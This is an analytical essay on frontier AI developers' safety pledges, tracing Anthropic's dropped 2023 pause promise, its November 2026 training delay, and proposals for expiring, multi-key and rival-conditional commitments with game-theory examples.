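Employees can see evidence that a company hides from the public, and unlike invited evaluators, they don't need special permission to be there. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to the Assembly's analysis, late changes to the bill removed protection for contractors, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary still includes them. Excluding contractors could leave many of the people who test models or label their outputs unprotected.

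Legal protection also works better for warnings about a definite event, such as a manager deleting a failed test, than for warnings about a matter of judgment. A researcher who thinks a risk the company rated "low" is actually high may have only a disagreement with colleagues who have seen the same evidence.

Such a disagreement can still change a company's behaviour if the researcher makes it public. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Within days, Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, which Ough describes as a response to the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation.

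## Whether a developer should make a pledge irrevocable

A company that becomes more careful under public pressure can become less careful once the pressure fades. An irrevocable pledge would prevent that, but it would also stop the company from correcting a bad rule. Anthropic faced this choice over its promise to pause, which it made in 2023 and dropped in 2026.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

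In September 2023, Anthropic made a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The May 2025 version of its policy, the last before the change, described what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready:

1. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve a quicker stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network.
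2. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.
3. Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability in the meantime. If a model in training caught up, it would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

The same two executives decided whether the safeguards were sufficient.

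The promise also had an escape clause. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund explain that the next version, from October 2024, broadened the clause in a footnote. If a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

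A careless competitor could therefore release Anthropic from its promise. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed the promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second situation, Anthropic would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

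Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. The company also concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but it described this as mostly a clarification.

Anthropic made the change mainly because of competition. It feared that if it paused, less careful companies would move ahead, although it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also found its thresholds more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Such ambiguous evidence was unlikely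 to persuade other companies or governments to act, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the safeguards for future models loosely enough to meet them easily. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely to ever pause even before the change. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

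### The pause of November 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed pretraining its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists these as separate steps, while *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) treats them as one.

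The training delay is better documented. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment. No incident prompted it. Nolan adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

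No rule compelled any of this. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard. The company's promise for when it has a clear lead probably didn't apply, since he also wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

So a company can pause without a binding pledge. But Anthropic will also judge for itself in January whether to resume, and this pause is weak evidence of what it would do if pausing threatened its business. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but the pause evidently didn't frighten them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes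 doesn't.

### The case for giving up the option

The argument for irrevocable pledges has three premises. The first is that the temptation to break a pledge grows with the stakes. Amodei warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A six-week pause uses up half of a three-month lead, and that lead is worth more as models become more valuable. The danger also grows, which gives a company some reason to be careful, but the company keeps most of the profit from going ahead, while the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

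Another premise is that reputation can't hold a company to its word. Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise before it had required a pause, even though the company had built much of its reputation on safety. This is good evidence, but weaker than it first looks, because the policy had contained an escape clause from the start, and a much broader one since October 2024, and Anthropic announced the change openly. Reputation may have made the company candid without making it keep the promise. Amodei argues that reputation influences the industry through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. That may spread practices that are easy to copy, but it is less likely to sustain a pause that would make a company lose its lead.

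The last premise is that rivals will slow down only if they can rely on the promise. This is Schelling's argument for giving up an option, and it is the hardest of the premises to apply to AI. A rival has a reason to keep going if it doubts Anthropic's pause, but it might speed up and take the lead if it is certain of the pause. Certainty helps only if the rival would rather slow down together than win. The premise therefore supports reliable promises between companies but not an unconditional promise by one of them.

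### Five objections

Rules written early may be wrong. In 2023, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later, it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't require them. It also redefined its automated-research threshold three times between February and July 2026. If a chip had enforced any of the earlier definitions, the company would have been stuck with a rule it no longer believed in.

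A company correcting its own rules has more reason to notice the ones that are too strict than the ones that are too lax. An irrevocable pledge could therefore let the company tighten its rules freely and require outside consent only to loosen them. It could also cover only the simplest part of the policy, such as a date before which training can't start, and leave the definition of danger open to revision.

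A company bound by its pledge may also lose to a careless one. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of building the most powerful model first, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does. A careless rival has the other 40%, with a 15% risk. The overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%. Suppose a pause would cut the careful company's risk to 2% but shrink its lead. If the rival's chance of building the model first rises to 50%, the overall risk falls to 8.5%. If it rises to 70%, the overall risk rises to 11.1%. With these invented numbers, the pause reduces the overall risk only if the rival's chance stays below about 54%.

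This is a serious objection, but any company can regard itself as the careful one, so someone who accepts the objection from Anthropic has to explain why OpenAI or xAI couldn't use it too. Williams and Freund also point out that an escape clause based on this reasoning gives a company an incentive to claim it adds little to the risk even when it adds a lot. The objection is a good reason to make a pledge depend on what rivals do, as long as someone other than the company judges whether the rivals have done it.

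A company will be less willing to admit that it has crossed a threshold if doing so means halting a project, and its staff will look harder for evidence that it hasn't. Williams and Freund report this as one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. Consistent with this, Anthropic declared in November 2026, after softening the consequences, that it had met the automated-research threshold. But METR had published its findings five days earlier, which may explain the declaration just as well.

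One remedy is to require a developer to act as though a model has crossed a threshold unless it can show otherwise. Anthropic's old policy did this, and the company turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without being sure they were necessary. However, it found the cost of those safeguards reasonable. A company facing a long halt would try much harder to show that its model was below the threshold, so an outsider would have to judge the evidence.

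Nobody can fix a bug in an irrevocable mechanism. The DAO's investors recovered the money they lost to such a bug only because the network agreed to rewrite its ledger. A fault in a compute lock could shut down a service that hospitals use, or leave the chips unrestricted while everyone believed the lock was working. Simple code and careful checking make such faults less likely, and a mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, though not that the specification is sensible. A permanent lock with no override seems indefensible for anything as complicated as a training rule.

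Whoever holds the power to override a pledge gains power over the company, but somebody always has such power, and today it is the company's own executives and directors. An outside holder could have less power than they do if it could only accept or refuse changes that the company proposed. It could still demand favours for its consent, so one person or government shouldn't hold the override alone.

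### Pledges that expire

The binding commitment that Petrie and colleagues propose for AI chips lasts for a fixed period. A longer period gives rivals more warning but makes the company live with a mistake for longer. Suppose a company signs a 12-month commitment and extends it every month to keep a full year remaining. If it stops extending, its rivals have about a year to prepare, but the company must also obey the rule for that year, even if it stopped because the rule was wrong. A one-month commitment would let the company drop a bad rule sooner, but rivals that had shut down their own training projects might need three months to restart them. In that case, the commitment would have to last at least three months to give them useful warning.

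If a pledge expires unless it is renewed, the temptation to defect moves to the renewal date, and a company that expects a breakthrough may stop renewing just when the pledge matters most. Other companies would at least find out before that company was free to act, which they might not with an ordinary promise.

Anthropic's training delay would have suited this design well. Anthropic intended to wait at least six weeks anyway, so by locking its chips against large pretraining runs until January, it would have given up only the option of changing its mind. Rivals would then have had proof of the delay, at least for the locked chips. Chips with this kind of lock don't exist yet, but if Anthropic rented its machines, a cloud company could have agreed to refuse large pretraining runs before a set date.

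### Several keys and a delay

A longer-lasting pledge needs some way to change it. For example, the pledge could let a company tighten a rule immediately, but loosen it only after publishing the new text, waiting 60 days and getting signatures from three of five independent key holders.

Requiring signatures lets key holders refuse a bad change, and the wait gives employees, regulators and rivals time to object or prepare. Anthropic's current procedure provides much less of both protections. Its board approves changes and only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2025, Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect. Since February 2026, it has promised to publish it "prior to or on its effective date", so outsiders may get no advance notice.

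The number of signatures involves a trade-off. Suppose each holder independently has an 80% chance of judging a proposed change correctly:

| Signatures required | Chance that a bad change passes | Chance that a good change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 73.7% |

Requiring a fourth signature blocks most of the remaining bad changes, but it also blocks about a quarter of the good ones. These figures are valid if the holders make mistakes independently. If the company picks all five, or all five rely on the same briefing from the company, they may make the same mistakes.

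Urgent repairs can't wait 60 days. The five holders could have the power to waive the delay if they all agree, but only for a temporary change that lapses after, say, two weeks unless the company completes the normal procedure. A company could still invent an emergency, though it would have to deceive all five.

The keys must also control chips, weights or a deposit. If they control only the text of a policy, the company can ignore the policy without changing the text.

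### Pledges that depend on rivals

Unlike an expiry date or a set of keys, a conditional pledge might solve the problem of the careless rival, because it takes effect only when the rival is bound too.

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to restrain their development or race. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, and a higher number means the company prefers that outcome after weighing profit and danger.

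| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by racing whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory.

If A irrevocably and unconditionally promises to restrain itself, B will race, because B gets 4 from racing and only 3 from restraint. A then gets 0, which is less than it would have got by promising nothing.

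Each company could instead sign a pledge that binds it only if the other signs too. If both sign, each gets 3. If only one signs, neither is bound, so they race and get 1 each. Signing never leaves a company worse off than refusing, and it leaves it better off if the other signs.

This result depends on both companies preferring joint restraint to a race. If A is well ahead and values the race at 3.5, it won't sign. It would sign only if the terms let it keep some of its lead, or if the danger became clear enough to lower the value it puts on racing.

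It also depends on detecting cheats. Suppose B signs and then trains secretly on undeclared chips. If nobody notices, B gets 4. If A finds out in time, its own restriction lifts, both companies race and B gets 1. With a chance d of detection, B can expect

4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d,

which is less than 3 only if d is more than one third. If winning alone is worth 10 to B rather than 4, d has to be more than 78%. Verification that is good enough today may therefore fail as the prize grows.

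Before relying on such a pledge, each company must be able to verify several things about the other:

- The other's chips run the agreed restriction, which attestation could show.
- The other has no large supply of chips elsewhere, whether rented, hidden or owned by a partner.
- The other can't lift the restriction without outside key holders.
- Both restrictions start together, so that neither company is bound while the other is still free.
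- If one company breaks the agreement, the other's restriction lifts, but neither can free itself by inventing a breach.

Existing software can handle the simultaneous start, at least for money. A smart contract could hold A's safety bond and return it if B's hasn't arrived by an agreed date. Hidden chips are the hardest item on the list, and an inspector or court would probably have to decide whether a breach had occurred.

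Anthropic's promise to delay if its competitors have strong safety measures is already a conditional pledge, but Anthropic decides whether the condition holds. Also, if OpenAI adopted the same clause, each company could wait for the other to become careful first. They would avoid this by starting together.

If a pledge takes effect only after many companies sign it, any one of them can hold up the rest. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can take effect only after 44 named countries ratify it, and it is still not in force because several never have. Companies could avoid this by requiring signatures only from their closest competitors and adding others later. American companies that agree to limit their products might also break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's permission.

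Chinese developers might not join at the start. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Two American companies could therefore bind themselves for six months, with an extension only if the main Chinese developers had joined by then. They might accept this even if neither would accept a permanent limit.
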